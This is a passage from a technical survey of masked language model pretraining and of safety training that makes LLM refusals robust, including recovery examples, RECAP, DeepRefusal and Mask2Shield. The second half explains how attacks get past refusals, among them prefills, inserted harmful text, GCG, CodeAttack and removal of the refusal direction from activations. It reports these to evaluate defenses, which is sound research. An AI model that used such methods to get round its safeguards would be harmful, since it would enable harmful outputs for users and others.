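In *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested the 80-10-10 rule on larger networks that predicted 40% of tokens. After full fine-tuning, using only mask symbols beat 80-10-10 on four of five tasks, by 0.2 to 0.4 points. On the fifth, SST-2, which involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative, 80-10-10 scored 93.0 and mask symbols alone scored 92.8. They recommended using mask symbols alone.

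In their explanation, Wettig and colleagues distinguish the corruption rate from the prediction rate, the share of tokens that the network has to predict. Unchanged tokens are so easy to predict that they count towards neither, so under 80-10-10 a nominal rate of 40% gives only 36% useful predictions. The two rates also have opposite effects on the MNLI score, which was 84.5 with both at 40%. Halving the prediction rate lowered it to 83.7, while halving the corruption rate raised it to 85.7. To halve only the corruption rate, they had to process each sequence twice with different tokens hidden. They also pretrained each version only once, so chance differences between runs could account for gaps of a few tenths of a point.

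Liao, Thulke and colleagues (2022), in *Mask More and Mask Later*, found the opposite. To reduce the computation needed for pretraining, they kept mask symbols out of most of the network. Their encoder processes only the ordinary tokens, and a small two-layer decoder adds the mask symbols and predicts the tokens they replaced. They discard the decoder before fine-tuning. Averaged over three tasks, 80-10-10 scored 88.9 and mask symbols alone scored 88.2. With a different decoder, the scores were 88.6 and 87.9.

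The two studies used networks of similar size, the same masking rate of 40% and versions of the same short training recipe. The most relevant difference is where the mask symbol enters the network. In Wettig and colleagues' networks, it passes through every layer, and fine-tuning keeps them all. In Liao and colleagues' networks, the encoder never receives the symbol under either rule, so 80-10-10 can't be helping by making the encoder less used to it.

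A more likely reason is that random and unchanged tokens pass through the encoder, and the network has to predict the original word at those positions. With mask symbols alone, every prediction is at a position that only the discarded decoder handles, so the encoder learns only by supplying context. Liao and colleagues likewise concluded that the network needs to predict some unchanged tokens. Masking 80% and leaving 20% unchanged scored 89.0 in their first version, about as well as the full mixture, but 88.2 in the second, below the full mixture, so the random tokens seem to matter in some designs.

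The two findings are compatible if the rule's value depends on which parts of the network would be trained directly on prediction without the rule. Neither study tested this explanation in isolation.

### Getting rid of the mask symbol

*ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) redesigned the training task so that the main network, the only one kept for fine-tuning, never receives a mask symbol. A small masked encoder called the generator fills in the hidden tokens with plausible guesses. The main network then receives the completed text and predicts whether each token is original or a replacement. If the generator guesses the right token, that token counts as original.

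This removes the mask symbol and lets the network learn from all the tokens instead of 15% of them. Clark and colleagues separated the effects of these two changes by training models on a series of intermediate tasks and scoring them on GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests.

| Task | Input at chosen positions | What the network predicts | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80-10-10 | Original word, at 15% of positions | 82.2 |
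| Replace MLM | Generator's guesses | Original word, at 15% of positions | 82.4 |
| ELECTRA 15% | Generator's guesses | Original or replaced, at 15% of positions | 82.4 |
| All-Tokens MLM | Generator's guesses | Original word, at all positions | 84.3 |
| ELECTRA | Generator's guesses | Original or replaced, at all positions | 85.0 |

"Replace MLM" is the most important control for the mismatch. It keeps BERT's task but gives the network plausible words instead of the usual mixture, and it gained only 0.2 points. Predicting every token added another 1.9 points. Clark and colleagues concluded that 80-10-10 does not fully solve the mismatch, but their result also suggests that little of the problem remained after fine-tuning. They took each score from repeated fine-tuning of a single pretrained network, so the 0.2-point gain is uncertain.

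Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, had already argued that 80-10-10 could not solve the problem. The unchanged share has to stay small, because otherwise the task becomes trivial, so most of the chosen tokens must still be masked. Their alternative is to predict the tokens one at a time in a random order $z$, using only the tokens that come earlier in that order:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\sum_{t} \log p_\theta\big(x_{z_t} \mid x_{z_{<t}}\big)\right]$$

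For the sentence "my dog is hairy" and the order 3, 1, 4, 2, the network predicts "is" first, then "my" given "is", then "hairy" given both, and finally "dog" given the other three words. It uses words on both sides of "dog" without a mask symbol. The words keep their original positions, and only the order of prediction changes. The first predictions in any order have almost no context, which slowed learning, so XLNet predicts only the last few tokens in each order.

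To predict "dog", the network needs to be given the word's position, second in the sentence, but not the word. Yang and colleagues therefore gave the network two sets of internal representations, one with the content of each position and one without, and dropped the second set for fine-tuning. Clark and colleagues pointed out that dropping it makes fine-tuning differ from pretraining, so XLNet may not have removed the mismatch entirely.

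XLNet beat BERT on 20 tasks, but the margin doesn't measure how much the mask symbol hurt BERT, because XLNet also had an architecture with a longer memory. It also predicted hidden words in sequence, whereas BERT predicts each one independently. If both words of "Hong Kong" are hidden, BERT can't use its prediction of one to help predict the other.

### Capacity spent on the mask symbol

Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, looked for the mismatch inside the network. A network represents each token as a list of numbers, 768 of them in the RoBERTa model they studied, a successor to BERT. They asked how many of these dimensions the network uses for ordinary text. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the singular values of the table of all these lists, from largest to smallest, the effective rank is

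$$\text{rank}_{0.9} = \min\left\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i} \sigma_i^2} \geq 0.9\right\}.$$

Meng and colleagues fed RoBERTa 5 million tokens of text, once with 15% masked and once intact. They measured the effective rank of each layer's representations, which is the number of directions needed to capture 90% of the variation. In nearly every layer, the effective rank was lower for the intact text, and the gap grew in the deeper layers. Some of the network's capacity was therefore used for the mask symbol and went unused on ordinary text.

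They also gave a theoretical argument that this has to happen:

1. At the input, all the masked positions have the same symbol and differ only in position, so their representations vary in few directions.
2. At the output, those positions have to support predictions of thousands of different words, which requires many directions.
3. If the masked positions only ever used directions that real words also use, repeated attention would push both sets of representations towards a single direction.
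4. This contradicts step 2, so some layer must use directions for masked positions that real words don't use.

Step 3 rests on the bound $R^l \le 4\epsilon\,(R^{l-1})^3$, where $R^l$ is the distance of layer $l$'s representations of real words from a single direction and $\epsilon$ depends on the network's weights. The measurement on RoBERTa is stronger evidence than this bound, because the bound guarantees shrinkage only when the starting distance is small enough, and its proof leaves out the feed-forward layers and residual connections, which are standard parts of the network.

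Meng and colleagues then removed mask symbols from the encoder and added a small decoder to handle them, much as Liao and colleagues had done. The average GLUE score after full fine-tuning rose from 85.2 to 86.1. Adding the decoder but leaving the symbols in the encoder gave 85.1, so the decoder alone did not cause the gain. Replacing mask symbols with random words avoided the wasted capacity but made the context less informative, and also gave 85.1.

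The most revealing variant kept the mask symbols in the encoder but replaced the encoder's output at those positions with a fresh symbol before decoding. It scored 85.9, achieving most of the full gain. The harm therefore seems to come mainly from making the encoder build up its predictions at masked positions, and much less from the symbol's presence in the text. This would also explain why "Replace MLM" gained so little, since it removed the symbol but still made the encoder predict words at the corrupted positions.

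The gain of 0.9 points shows that fine-tuning doesn't always repair the mismatch, although the size of the gain may depend on the design. Liao and colleagues' first version, which used 80-10-10 masking, scored 85.0 on GLUE. An ordinary masked encoder with the same masking rate and number of training steps got the same score but took more compute to train.

### What encoders do now

Some newer encoders have dropped 80-10-10. In *NeoBERT*, Le Breton, Fournier and colleagues (2025) modified a BERT-like model in a series of steps. One step raised the masking rate from 15% to 20% and replaced 80-10-10 with mask symbols alone, and GLUE performance fell by 0.7%. They attributed the drop to the higher rate but kept the change because they expected it to help when training larger models for longer, though they lacked the resources to test this. Since they changed the rate and the mixture together,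 either could have caused the drop.

*The Role of Vocabularies in Learning Sparse Representations for Ranking* (2025) describes a search encoder that still uses both the 15% rate and the 80-10-10 rule. *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) gives a principled reason for dropping the 80-10-10 rule. Its model also uses the mask symbol during fine-tuning, to represent unknown words, so its developers mask every chosen token in pretraining. The same reasoning applies to masked diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in mask symbols.

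Recent experiments have focused more on how much to mask. Wettig and colleagues found that larger models do better with higher masking rates, and that 40% was best for their largest model. In *UltraBERT*, Park, Lee and Kang (2026) trained encoders of three sizes on trillions of tokens, far more than earlier studies used, and found that lower rates were better for classification at every size. They argue that high rates had looked better because they make a network learn faster, an advantage that disappears once training is long enough.

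The same point applies to changing the masking rate over time. In *Learning Better Masking for Better Language Model Pre-training*, Yang, Zhang and Zhao (2022) started at about 30% and reduced the rate almost to zero, which matched ordinary training on a question-answering test with 35% fewer steps. In Park and colleagues' much longer runs, reducing the rate from 50% to 6% gave a GLUE score of 88.8, below the 89.5 from using 6% throughout. At smaller scale, *Entropy-aware Masking for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) reports no significant improvement from raising the rate from 15% to 40%.

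Varying which tokens are hidden also seems to help. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) describes a pilot in which a BERT model received each sequence 109 times, with either one fixed set of masked positions, ten sets in rotation, or a new set each time. The results, from three pretraining runs per condition, favoured greater variety. For the Turkish encoder *MoganBert-TR* (2026), the developers considered masking whole words instead of individual tokens, but estimated that this could affect at most 41% of the training text and kept masking random tokens without testing the alternative.

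The type of replacement may matter less when the masking rate is low. Park and colleagues compared ordinary masking with ELECTRA's method at matched corruption rates. ELECTRA's advantage on classification peaked at around 15%, the rate its designers used, and shrank towards 3% and 50%. There is so little corruption at 3% that its form hardly matters, while at 50% the generator has too little context to make plausible guesses.

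In Park and colleagues' smallest model, raising the masking rate from 6% to 50% lowered the GLUE score from 89.5 to 87.5 but raised the score on BEIR, a set of search tasks, from 43.5 to 45.0. Drawing a rate at random between 5% and 50% for each sequence gave about the same results as a constant 30%. Mixing only the two extremes, with four sequences at 5% for each one at 50%, worked better. The model scored 88.9 on GLUE and 44.7 on BEIR when both kinds of sequence shared an output layer, and 89.4 and 45.1 when each had its own. The two rates had conflicting effects on the shared layer, and separate layers let one model come close to the low-rate model on GLUE and the high-rate model on BEIR.

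## Training on partly corrupted responses, reasoning and activations

A model that has learned to refuse only at the start of a response needs training examples in which something has already gone wrong. A developer can create them by corrupting the context. BERT's training used masked and random words, while the methods below use harmful text, flawed reasoning or altered activations. For each method, the developer must decide where the corruption comes from, how much to use, how many examples to leave clean, and which tokens to include in the loss.

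### Recovery examples

Qi and colleagues built recovery examples from triplets, each with a harmful instruction $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model receives the instruction and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, and has to continue with the refusal. The objective also includes harmless instructions $x'$ with ordinary responses $y'$:

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

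The procedure had five steps:

1. They gathered 256 harmful instructions, mostly from an existing red-teaming dataset, and made sure that none appeared in their tests.
2. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals, and a copy of it with the safeguards fine-tuned away wrote the harmful answers.
3. For each safety example, they set $k$ to 0 with a probability of 50% and otherwise drew it at random from 1 to 100.
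4. They computed the loss on the refusal alone. The harmful tokens served only as context, because a loss on them would have taught the model to write them.
5. Each batch combined 16 safety examples with 64 harmless instructions. The original model had answered these itself, so they discouraged changes to its ordinary behaviour.

The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2, which matches 16 examples out of 80. Half of the safety examples had no prefill, so only about 10% of the objective's weight fell on corrupted contexts. The run was also short, with 160 updates from ten passes over 256 triplets in batches of 16.

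This training reduced the success rate of 10-token prefills from 51.5% to 2.9%, and of 40-token prefills from 57.0% to 4.5%. It helped less against attacks that change the prompt. GCG searches for a string of characters that, when added to the request, makes a compliant opening more likely. Its success rate on the HEx-PHI instructions fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's responses with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

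GPT-4 scored the responses for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The 2.9% therefore excludes responses that gave some harmful help before stopping. The baseline was the original model, which had received no extra training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the harmful openings from the effect of additional refusal training.

In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same safety data with and without harmful openings. Prefill attacks succeeded between 10.0% and 91.0% of the time, depending on the model, after training without the openings, and at most 3.0% of the time after training with them. The openings therefore caused most of the improvement.

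Recovery examples did not reliably help against CodeAttack, which disguises a harmful request as a piece of code to complete. Adding the harmful openings to the training responses reduced the attack's success rate from 58.8% to 46.7% on Llama-3-8B, left it at 73.9% on Gemma-7B, and raised it from 77.5% to 92.5% on Mistral-7B. A developer can expect recovery examples to fix the weakness to prefills with little effort, but can't count on them against attacks where the response has no harmful opening to recover from.

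### Training on the worst of several insertions

Recovery examples always put the harmful text first, although a response can also go wrong later on. Lyu and colleagues trained against this by inserting harmful text into refusals. They searched for the insertion that the current model would find hardest to recover from:

1. They cut a refusal off at 32 random positions and added the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer at each cut.
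2. They scored each of the 32 contexts by how much the model preferred to continue the harmful answer over starting to refuse again.
3. They kept the context with the highest score and trained the model to write the whole refusal from there.

With $s$ for a context, $h_{\text{next}}$ for the next $T$ tokens of the harmful answer, and $c_1, \dots, c_4$ for four short ways to restart a refusal, the score is

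$$\Phi(s) = \frac{1}{T}\log p_\theta(h_{\text{next}} \mid s) \;-\; \max_j \frac{1}{|c_j|}\log p_\theta(c_j \mid s).$$

Suppose that at one position the harmful continuation has an average log-probability of −0.5 per token and the most likely refusal has −2.0, so the score is 1.5. At another position the values are −1.0 and −0.8, so the score is −0.2. The method trains on the first position.

Lyu and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, all with half of the training weight on safety. One was trained on plain refusals, one on refusals after a 50-token harmful opening, and one on the worst insertions. The table gives attack success rates for harmful text of 25 and 100 tokens.

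| Training | Inserted, 25 tokens | Inserted, 100 tokens | Prefilled, 25 tokens | Prefilled, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Harmful openings | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Worst insertions | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Training on openings generalized only partly to insertions. Training on insertions worked about as well against prefills as training on openings, at least on this model. On Gemma-2-9b-it, 50-token prefills succeeded 18.1% of the time after training on insertions, compared with 13.5% after training on openings, although training on insertions reduced the success of 50-token insertions from 17.0% to 2.1%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on insertions matched or beat training on openings for all but the shortest prefills. The Gemma result suggests some overfitting to the kind of corruption used in training, which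 a developer could guard against by mixing openings and insertions.

The version trained on openings simplified Qi and colleagues' method by giving every safety example a harmful opening of exactly 50 tokens, instead of leaving some examples clean and varying the length. Both corrupted versions became much weaker against prefills longer than the 50 tokens they had trained on, so varying the length would probably have helped.

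It is also unclear how much the search contributes, because the main comparison has no version trained on insertions at a single random position. That version would need far less compute, since the search scores 32 contexts against one harmful continuation and four refusals, which takes 160 evaluations for each training example. Lyu and colleagues report that GCG's success rate fell from 34.5% on the original Llama-2 to 2.5% on the insertion-trained version. But they did not run this test on the other two versions, so ordinary refusal training might account for part of the drop.

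### Corrupted reasoning in reinforcement learning

Models that reason before answering can go wrong in their reasoning as well as in the reply. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this by making models continue each other's reasoning. It used small Qwen and Llama models that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. The 32-billion-parameter model responded safely to 72.2% of 313 harmful prompts on its own, but to only 35.1% when its reasoning began with 200 words from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 14.0% to 51.1% when it continued the 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning. Both models tended to follow the reasoning they were given.

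Peng and colleagues' method, RECAP, supplies the bad starts that a model rarely produces for itself in reinforcement learning:

1. For each harmful prompt, a weakly safety-trained 7-billion-parameter model writes five pieces of reasoning. A safety classifier picks out an unsafe one, or the least safe if none qualifies, and the method keeps its first 500 words.
2. For harmless prompts that look risky, the same 7-billion-parameter model first goes through training that makes it refuse too much. It then writes over-cautious reasoning.
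3. Half of the harmful and risky-looking prompts get these prefills. The other half stay clean, as do all the mathematics problems in the training set.
4. The model in training writes 16 continuations for each prompt, each with further reasoning and a final response.
5. The method rewards safe responses to harmful prompts, helpful responses to harmless ones and correct answers in mathematics. The reward depends only on the final response.

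The training set had 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless ones and 3,000 mathematics problems, so a corruption rate of 50% on the first two groups meant that 20% of all prompts had a prefill.

If every prefill were unsafe and every correct response a refusal, the model could learn to refuse whenever its reasoning seemed to have gone wrong. Including over-cautious prefills prevents this, because the model then has to judge the request itself.

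RECAP compares each of the 16 rewards $R_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_{16})}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_{16})}$$

Training makes the tokens of a continuation more likely if this advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. For example, if 4 of the 16 continuations recover and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the recoveries get an advantage of about 1.73 and the rest get about −0.58. Only tokens after the prefill receive a gradient. If the loss included the prefill, each recovery would also make the unsafe reasoning before it more likely.

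The method drops any prompt on which all 16 continuations do well or all fail, so it can only strengthen recoveries that the model already makes sometimes. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model already recovered often enough for this to work. Before training, it responded safely to 45% of harmful prompts even with unsafe reasoning prefilled.

The main comparison was with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts without prefills. Higher scores are better throughout the table.

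| Test | Llama 8B: before | Ordinary RL | RECAP | Qwen 14B: before | Ordinary RL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe on harmful prompts (StrongREJECT) | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 68.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| The same, with unsafe reasoning prefilled | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| Safe on jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 | 34.4 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
| Safe on jailbreaks (FORTRESS) | 60.8 | 68.9 | 86.8 | 57.9 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
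| Helpful on harmless look-alikes (XSTest) | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |

The gains on jailbreaks are the most useful result for a developer because those tests had no prefill, which means that training on the corrupted half of the data also helped the model with clean contexts. On WildJailbreak, the model reconsidered the request during its reasoning in 74.2% of cases after RECAP training, compared with 43.9% after ordinary training.

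Two results suggest that the model did not just learn to spot where another model's text stops and its own begins. If it had, its first reconsiderations should cluster just after the prefill, but 69% of them came after the first quarter of its own reasoning. The source of the prefills also mattered little. A Qwen model trained with prefills from a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored almost the same as one trained with prefills from another Qwen model.

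On clean prompts from WildJailbreak, ordinary training was ahead early in the run, and RECAP overtook it only later. A developer who compares the two after a short pilot could wrongly conclude that the prefills do harm.

### Tests under attacks that RECAP did not train on

Peng and colleagues tried two stronger attacks on the reasoning. In the first, the attacker replaces all of the reasoning, so the model has to answer immediately. The two RECAP models gave safe responses to 98.1% and 96.5% of StrongREJECT prompts, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% after ordinary training. In the second, the attacker lets the model reason, tells it to ignore the discussion so far, and inserts the unsafe reasoning again. After three rounds, the RECAP model was safe on 97.4% of prompts and the ordinarily trained model on 69.7%.

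Both attacks resemble the training because they insert unsafe reasoning. Attacks on the prompt are a harder test of whether the skill generalizes. Against three versions of CodeAttack, the 8-billion-parameter model gave safe responses 52% to 63% of the time after ordinary training and 79% to 85% after RECAP. RECAP also raised the rate from 61.2% to 84.0% against ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and hides it inside an innocent scenario, and from 71.0% to 88.1% against GCG. These improvements are large, and the attacks don't resemble the prefills, but 12% to 21% of responses were still unsafe. The near-perfect scores on prefilled reasoning are weak evidence of how the model will fare against a new kind of attack.

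GPT-4o judged most of the safety results, so a training method could in principle score higher by producing responses that GPT-4o rates as safe but people would not. Three people checked this on 250 responses from StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak. They rated 82.0% of the ordinary model's responses and 92.8% of RECAP's as safe, compared with 82.4% and 93.6% for GPT-4o. That rules out the judge as the main source of the gain on those two tests. The check did not cover the code and GCG attacks, where responses can be harder to classify.

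The comparison with an earlier method, Backtracking, is less informative. Backtracking uses supervised fine-tuning and DPO to teach a model to write a special reset token when its response goes wrong and then start again. It scored 67.5% with prefilled reasoning, below even ordinary reinforcement learning, but the difference could come from the training algorithm as much as from the way the model recovers.

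### How much to corrupt, and with what

Peng and colleagues varied the corrupted share from 25% to 100% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using only the harmful and risky-looking prompts and prefilling only the harmful ones. As the share rose, safety improved and then declined. A 50% share gave the best balance between safety and helpfulness.

When every harmful prompt in training comes with 500 words of corrupted reasoning already written, and those words receive no gradient, the model learns to repair bad reasoning on such prompts but never practises starting its own. In ordinary use it has to start the reasoning itself, which is why training on 100% corrupted examples made it less safe there than training on a mix of corrupted and clean examples.

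Helpfulness on harmless prompts also fell as the corrupted share grew. This result may not apply to the full method, because the experiment left out the over-cautious prefills meant to prevent over-refusal.

Qi and colleagues also left half of their safety examples clean. In both methods, the 50% refers only to safety prompts. Across all training, corrupted contexts accounted for just 10% of the objective's weight with recovery examples and 20% of the prompts with RECAP. Neither group tested corrupting half of an entire training set. The evidence for the best share comes from a single model at a handful of settings, so it might also differ for a larger model or one with stronger safety training.

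Safety generally rose as prefills grew from 100 to 500 words, without a loss of helpfulness, but both safety and helpfulness declined at 700 words. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model came to rely too much on the prefills.

In the third comparison, which concerned the content of the prefills, training with safe reasoning as the prefill left the model clearly less safe than training without prefills. A model given good reasoning can earn its reward by following it, so it doesn't practise correcting bad reasoning. Safe prefills also make it likely that all 16 continuations will succeed, in which case the method drops the prompt. Developers who use prefills to steer a model towards good responses during reinforcement learning should check how it behaves without them.

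### Removing the refusal direction during training

Corrupted text covers only failures that someone thought to write down. Another approach is to corrupt the network's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer, so that the model has to refuse without part of its usual computation.

DeepRefusal, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, builds on earlier work which found that refusal depends heavily on one direction in these activations. To find it, they average the activations over harmful prompts and over harmless prompts, and subtract one average from the other:

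$$d = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

This gives a candidate direction for each layer and for several token positions. They choose the one that best makes the model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when removed. If $\hat{d}$ is this direction scaled to length 1, removing it from an activation $a$ gives $a - (\hat{d}^\top a)\,\hat{d}$. For example, if $a = (3, 4)$ and $\hat{d} = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$.

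Their measurements show that jailbreak prompts weaken the activation along this direction, so removing it imitates a successful jailbreak without anyone having to write one. During training, DeepRefusal removes it at random from layer $l$ and token $t$:

$$a'_{l,t} = a_{l,t} - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,(\hat{d}^\top a_{l,t})\,\hat{d}$$

$Q_l$ controls whether the layer is affected at all, and $M_{l,t}$ controls which of its tokens are affected. Each equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. At the recommended $p = 0.5$, the method removes the direction from 25% of layer-token pairs on average. The method makes separate draws for three parts of each layer.

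The training data also contain harmful openings of 20 to 25 tokens, and the safety examples have a weight of 0.2, as in Qi and colleagues' method. One pass over 2,000 harmful and 4,500 harmless examples took about 45 minutes on a single GPU.

Xie and colleagues report that DeepRefusal reduces attack success by about 95%. Averaged over the six attacks and four models in their main results, success fell from about 63% to 6%, a slightly smaller reduction of about 91%. Two cases account for about 85% of the success that remained. CodeAttack still succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral-7B, and removing the refusal direction from Llama-2-7B after training still worked 36.9% of the time.

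The method trains the model to refuse under two kinds of corruption, harmful openings and removal of the refusal direction. In an experiment on Llama-3-8B, training on only one kind gave almost no protection against the other. Leaving out the harmful openings raised the success rate of prefill attacks from 0.4% to 83.7%, and that of GCG from 2% to 50%. Without training on removal of the refusal direction, prefill attacks succeeded only 3.0% of the time, but an attacker who removed the direction succeeded 77.7% of the time.

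CodeAttack is the main exception to this pattern. Removing the direction during training, without any harmful openings, cut the attack's success rate to 5.2%, compared with 58.8% after ordinary refusal training. The training contained nothing like CodeAttack, so this is good evidence of transfer on this model, but the Mistral result shows that transfer can fail on another.

The probability $p$ controls a trade-off with over-refusal, as the results for Llama-3-8B show:

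| $p$ | Average share removed | GCG success | Success when an attacker removes the direction | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50.0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 34.0% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 22.0% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Nearly all the protection against attacks that remove the direction appears as $p$ rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Such attacks require access to the model's internals, so they matter most for models whose weights are public. For a company that keeps its weights private, $p = 0.3$ might be the better choice, because it reduced CodeAttack's success to 0.8% and caused fewer needless refusals. But GCG still succeeded 22% of the time, which is a reason for caution because attackers can sometimes find a string on an open model that also works on a closed one.

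DeepRefusal's effect on over-refusal also depends on the model. Compared with training on the same data with harmful openings alone, it raised over-refusal from 20.0% to 29.0% on Llama-3-8B but lowered it from 36.0% to 8.5% on Mistral-7B. General knowledge and mathematics scores changed little. Llama-3-8B's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation quality out of 10, fell from 6.89 to 5.94. Ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered it to 6.27, so about two thirds of the loss came from the data and not from the altered activations.

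DeepRefusal may also help with low-resource languages, because it trains the model to refuse even when the refusal direction is only weakly active. On requests translated into five languages, including Tamil and Marathi, attack success on Llama-3-8B fell from 20–29% to below 1%. In this test, Xie and colleagues compared the trained model only with the original, so further refusal training of any kind might have produced some of the improvement.

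### Searching for harmful perturbations and adding noise

DeepRefusal always removes the same direction. Latent adversarial training instead searches for a new change to the activations at each step. In its targeted form, it looks for the small change $\delta$ that makes a harmful answer $h$ most likely, then trains the model to give the refusal $r$ despite it:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \log p_\theta(h \mid x; \delta), \qquad \min_\theta\; -\log p_\theta(r \mid x; \delta^*)$$

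The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change small enough that the network still produces sensible text. In Xie and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, the method stopped prefills completely and held GCG's success rate to 2%. Although the search adapts to the current model, removing the refusal direction still succeeded 91.0% of the time, and CodeAttack succeeded 49.2% of the time. The model's score on grade-school math problems dropped from 75.4 to 60.4, compared with 72.4 for DeepRefusal.

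Random noise is cheaper because it needs no search. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, first used it as an attack. They drew random numbers $\delta$, rescaled them to have the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ as the activation $a$, and added the result to one layer as the model wrote each token:

$$\delta' = \mu(a) + \frac{\delta - \mu(\delta)}{\sigma(\delta)}\,\sigma(a)$$

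On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 96 of 100 requests got a harmful response when this perturbation was applied to at least one of the layers tested individually, and 41 did when it was applied to the most vulnerable layer. The noise is as large as the signal, because a vector with the same mean and standard deviation as the activation also has the same length, although Gu and colleagues describe such perturbations as minor. The result shows that safe behaviour can break down when a layer is badly disturbed, but it is weaker evidence about small disturbances.

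Their defence, layer-wise adversarial patch training, adds the same noise at a layer where the attack had worked and trains the model to produce its original safe response anyway. After 20 training steps, they average the new model's parameters with the original's, which gives up some protection to preserve general ability.

At the most vulnerable layer, the method cut attack success from 36% to 13% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 35% to 30% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gu and colleagues say that general ability stayed stable, but they chose the averaging weight to keep scores on one of their two ability tests, CommonsenseQA, within five points of the original. Scores on the other, a mathematics test, fell by up to five points, though they rose for one model. The main test used the same kind of noise as the training, and the same automated judge, QwQ-32B, selected the attacks for the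 training set and scored the results. Developers have little reason to prefer this method to DeepRefusal until someone tests it more thoroughly on other attacks.

### Masking the dimensions that support refusal

Anyone who has a model's weights can look for the individual dimensions that respond to harmful requests and set them to zero. *Mask2Shield* turns this attack into a form of training. Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, hide the dimensions that contribute most to refusal, so that the model has to learn to refuse with the others:

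1. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the model and record the activations in its feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately.
2. For each set of activations, they train a simple classifier to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. They select the dimensions that point towards "harmful" with a weight more than three standard deviations from the average.
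3. On harmful examples, they set these dimensions to zero for the first 50 response tokens and train the model to refuse.
4. On harmless examples, they leave the network intact and train it to match the predictions of a frozen copy of the original model.

The combined loss for a harmful prompt $x$ with refusal $r$ and a harmless prompt $x'$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\big[-\log p_\theta^{\,\text{masked}}(r \mid x)\big] + \lambda_2\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x')\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big),$$

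where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the two and the second term averages over the tokens of the original model's answer. All the parameters stay trainable. The masked dimensions can't help to reduce the first term, so the rest of the network has to do it. DeepRefusal alters the activations on harmless examples too, whereas here the network is always intact on them, and the frozen copy penalises any drift towards refusing them.

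Training on about 600 pairs of examples was enough to make the attack much less effective. Across ten model configurations, the attack produced between 80 and 279 harmful responses to 313 prompts before training, and between 1 and 44 (at most 14%) afterwards.

Ying and colleagues let the attacker examine the trained model and select dimensions again, using a different selection rule. This is a stronger test than removing the dimensions masked during training, which the model had already learned to do without. The attack's low success rates therefore suggest that the training did not just move refusal into another small group of dimensions that the attacker could find in the same way. TwinBreak, an attack that removes parameters over several rounds, also became less effective on the four models tested, though by varying amounts.

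Low attack success can also mean that the model no longer works. When Ying and colleagues removed progressively more dimensions, attack success stayed below 6% at every level, but by the time 10% were removed, one small Qwen model produced only invalid text. Tests like this therefore have to count incoherent responses separately from safe ones.

The attacker in these experiments could only delete dimensions. Ying and colleagues don't claim that the training also protects against removing the refusal direction, which is spread over many dimensions. Latent adversarial training defended against prefills but not against removal of the refusal direction, so a developer who plans to release a model's weights should test that attack separately.

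## Training on the model's own outputs

A response can go wrong even without a prefill or other interference. One cause is exposure bias, which arises because a model is trained to continue reference text but must continue its own text when used. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) describes the typical result, in which the model rarely recovers from an unlikely opening and drifts into seemingly random text. The remedy is to have the model write responses during training and correct it on them.

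### How mistakes accumulate

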